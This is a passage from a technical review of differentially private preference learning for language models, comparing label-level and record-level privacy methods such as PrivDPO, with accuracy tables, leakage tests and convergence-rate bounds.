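Because of this equivalence, annotators could flip their own answers before sending them, which would give local privacy with the same training results. The developer could also make several passes over the same flipped answers without raising ε. PrivDPO draws fresh noise on every pass, so each pass adds another ε, and Jiang and colleagues use only one.

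It also clarifies their comparison with randomised response, because their baseline trains on the flipped answers without correcting for the flips. These are the shares of HH-RLHF test pairs that each model got right:

| | No privacy | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Uncorrected, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | Uncorrected, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 62.5% | 59.8% | 58.8% | 56.9% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 64.8% | 63.6% | 60.3% | 59.4% | 58.6% |
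| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 66.2% | 64.9% | 62.7% | 61.1% | 59.0% |

PrivDPO loses between one and three points at ε = 1, and about five at ε = 0.5. The correction matters more for the size of the implied rewards. At ε = 0.5, PrivDPO's average reward gap between the preferred and rejected replies is about four times as large as the gap without the correction for all three models. This nearly matches the theory of randomised response, in which an uncorrected fit shrinks small gaps by a factor of 1/r, or 4.1 here. As in the surveys, flipping answers distorts the scores more than their order.

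The r² rule also suggests why ε = 1 works so well. For evenly matched pairs, the 161,000 randomised answers carry about as much information as 34,000 true ones, which is still a large dataset. At ε = 0.5, they carry about as much as 9,700.

Jiang and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 compare the models' responses at ε = 0.5. On HH-RLHF, PrivDPO beat the same model before DPO in 61% to 75% of comparisons, and beat non-private DPO in 40% to 49%. Each main result comes from a single run, although results varied little across preliminary repeated runs.

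For larger Qwen models, accuracy at ε = 0.5 was 63% with 7 billion parameters and 65% with both 14 billion and 32 billion. The reported results include no non-private scores for these models, so they show that the method runs at this scale but not how much privacy reduces accuracy.

The leakage test used an attacker who knows the prompt and both responses and guesses which response was preferred. After ordinary DPO, the attacker's accuracy improved by 7 to 10 points more on training pairs than on test pairs. With PrivDPO at ε = 0.5, this gap was below one point on all three datasets.

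Training before DPO can also leak preference labels, because developers usually start by fine-tuning the model on the preferred responses. Jiang and colleagues fine-tune on both responses in each pair equally, so this stage uses no preference labels. They criticise a rival label-privacy method, PROPS (Teku and colleagues, 2025), because they say it fine-tunes on part of the data without privacy. By their account, PROPS also trains in several stages and combines label privacy with a scheme in which separately trained models vote on labels.

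### Randomised answers with a cautious reward

Randomised response also works with a separate reward model. Wu, Thareja and colleagues, whose fit to the flipped answers came up earlier, turn the fitted reward into a policy in a way that allows for gaps in the data:

1. Fit a reward r̄ by maximising the likelihood of the flipped answers.
2. Subtract a penalty from the reward of each response. The penalty is larger for responses unlike those the reference model usually writes.
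3. Use the formula for π* with the reduced reward.

The penalty addresses a common failure. If the data contain almost no poems, the estimated reward of a poem may be far too high by chance, and a policy trained to maximize the estimate will start producing poems. Cho and Sun avoid the problem by assuming that the reference model covers everything any candidate policy might produce. With the penalty, the reference model only needs to cover what the best policy produces.

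Under label privacy, this penalty needs no added noise because it depends on the prompts and responses but not on the preference labels. Under record-level privacy, a developer who calculated it from the private prompts would have to add noise to it as well. Even without privacy, though, the penalty is difficult to calculate for a large neural network, because it requires working out how far two plausible reward models could disagree about a response.

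If rewards lie between 0 and R, the loss in value is at most of order

ηD² × (e^R/r²) × log|F|/N,

where |F| is the number of reward functions under consideration and D² measures how well the reference model covers the best policy's responses. Wu, Thareja and colleagues summarise the rate as 1/((e^ε − 1)²N) and prove a matching lower bound. The summary is meant for small ε. At ε = 5, it would imply that randomised answers are thousands of times better than true ones, whereas the factor 1/r² correctly approaches 1.

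Zhou and colleagues give a slower rate, 1/((e^ε − 1)√N), for the same kind of privacy, but their loss counts only the reward and leaves out the KL term. The error in the fitted reward shrinks as 1/√N in both cases, and including the KL term makes the loss proportional to the square of that error. The faster rate therefore comes from using a different loss and doesn't mean that the policy earns more reward from the same answers.

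In the online version, the developer collects new answers while training. In each round the system writes two responses to a new prompt, one from the current policy and one chosen to explore, and the person's answer passes through randomised response before the system stores it. The total loss in value over T rounds is at most of order

d_F log(|F|T)/(e^ε − 1)²,

where d_F measures how long new prompts can keep exposing things the reward model doesn't know. The total grows only with the logarithm of T, so the average loss per round falls almost as fast as 1/T.

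### What label privacy gains, and what it doesn't prove

These are the language-model experiments side by side.

| | Protected unit | Where the noise goes | Largest model | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu, Inan and colleagues | Record | Gradients at all three stages | GPT-2 Large | 1 to 8 |
| Cho and Sun | Record | Gradients of a linear reward | Gemma-2B-IT | 0.5 to 2 |
| Chen, Tang and colleagues | Record | Gradients of DPO or PPO | Llama, 8 billion weights | 1 to 10 |
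| Jiang and colleagues | Answer | The answer's effect on the DPO loss | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 0.5 to 2 |

When the prompts and responses are public, there is a strong case that label privacy produces more useful models than record-level privacy. Each preference label affects the gradient in only one known direction, so the noise doesn't have to grow with the number of weights, and a developer can train every weight of a very large model. With the same 3-billion-weight model and data, Jiang and colleagues got 63.6% of test pairs right with label privacy at ε = 1, and 55% with record-level privacy at ε = 16.

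That comparison is strong evidence against adding noise to the gradients of all 3 billion weights, but not against record-level privacy in general. Cho and Sun's linear reward model reached 59.4% on HH-RLHF with a record-level guarantee of ε = 1, which also covers the answer, using a smaller model and a fifth of the comparisons. With the same noise on each weight, the noise vector for its 2,048 feature weights is more than 1,000 times shorter than the one for 3 billion weights.

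The 63.6% and 59.4% results come from different base models, amounts of data and numbers of trained weights, so the difference between them does not measure how much protecting prompts reduces performance. A fair test would fit the same linear reward to the same comparisons twice, once with label privacy and once with record-level privacy, and then compare both with PrivDPO. Cho and Sun include no label-private baseline, and Jiang and colleagues include no record-private linear reward.

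The choice of privacy method also depends on whether the developer is trusted. PrivDPO accepts the full accuracy loss of local privacy, even though the developer in these experiments holds all the true answers. With a linear reward, that developer could use the central method, which loses less accuracy because it adds noise only once, to the sum of the winning feature differences. A network with every layer trainable has no such sum, and randomising each answer is much easier to justify there.
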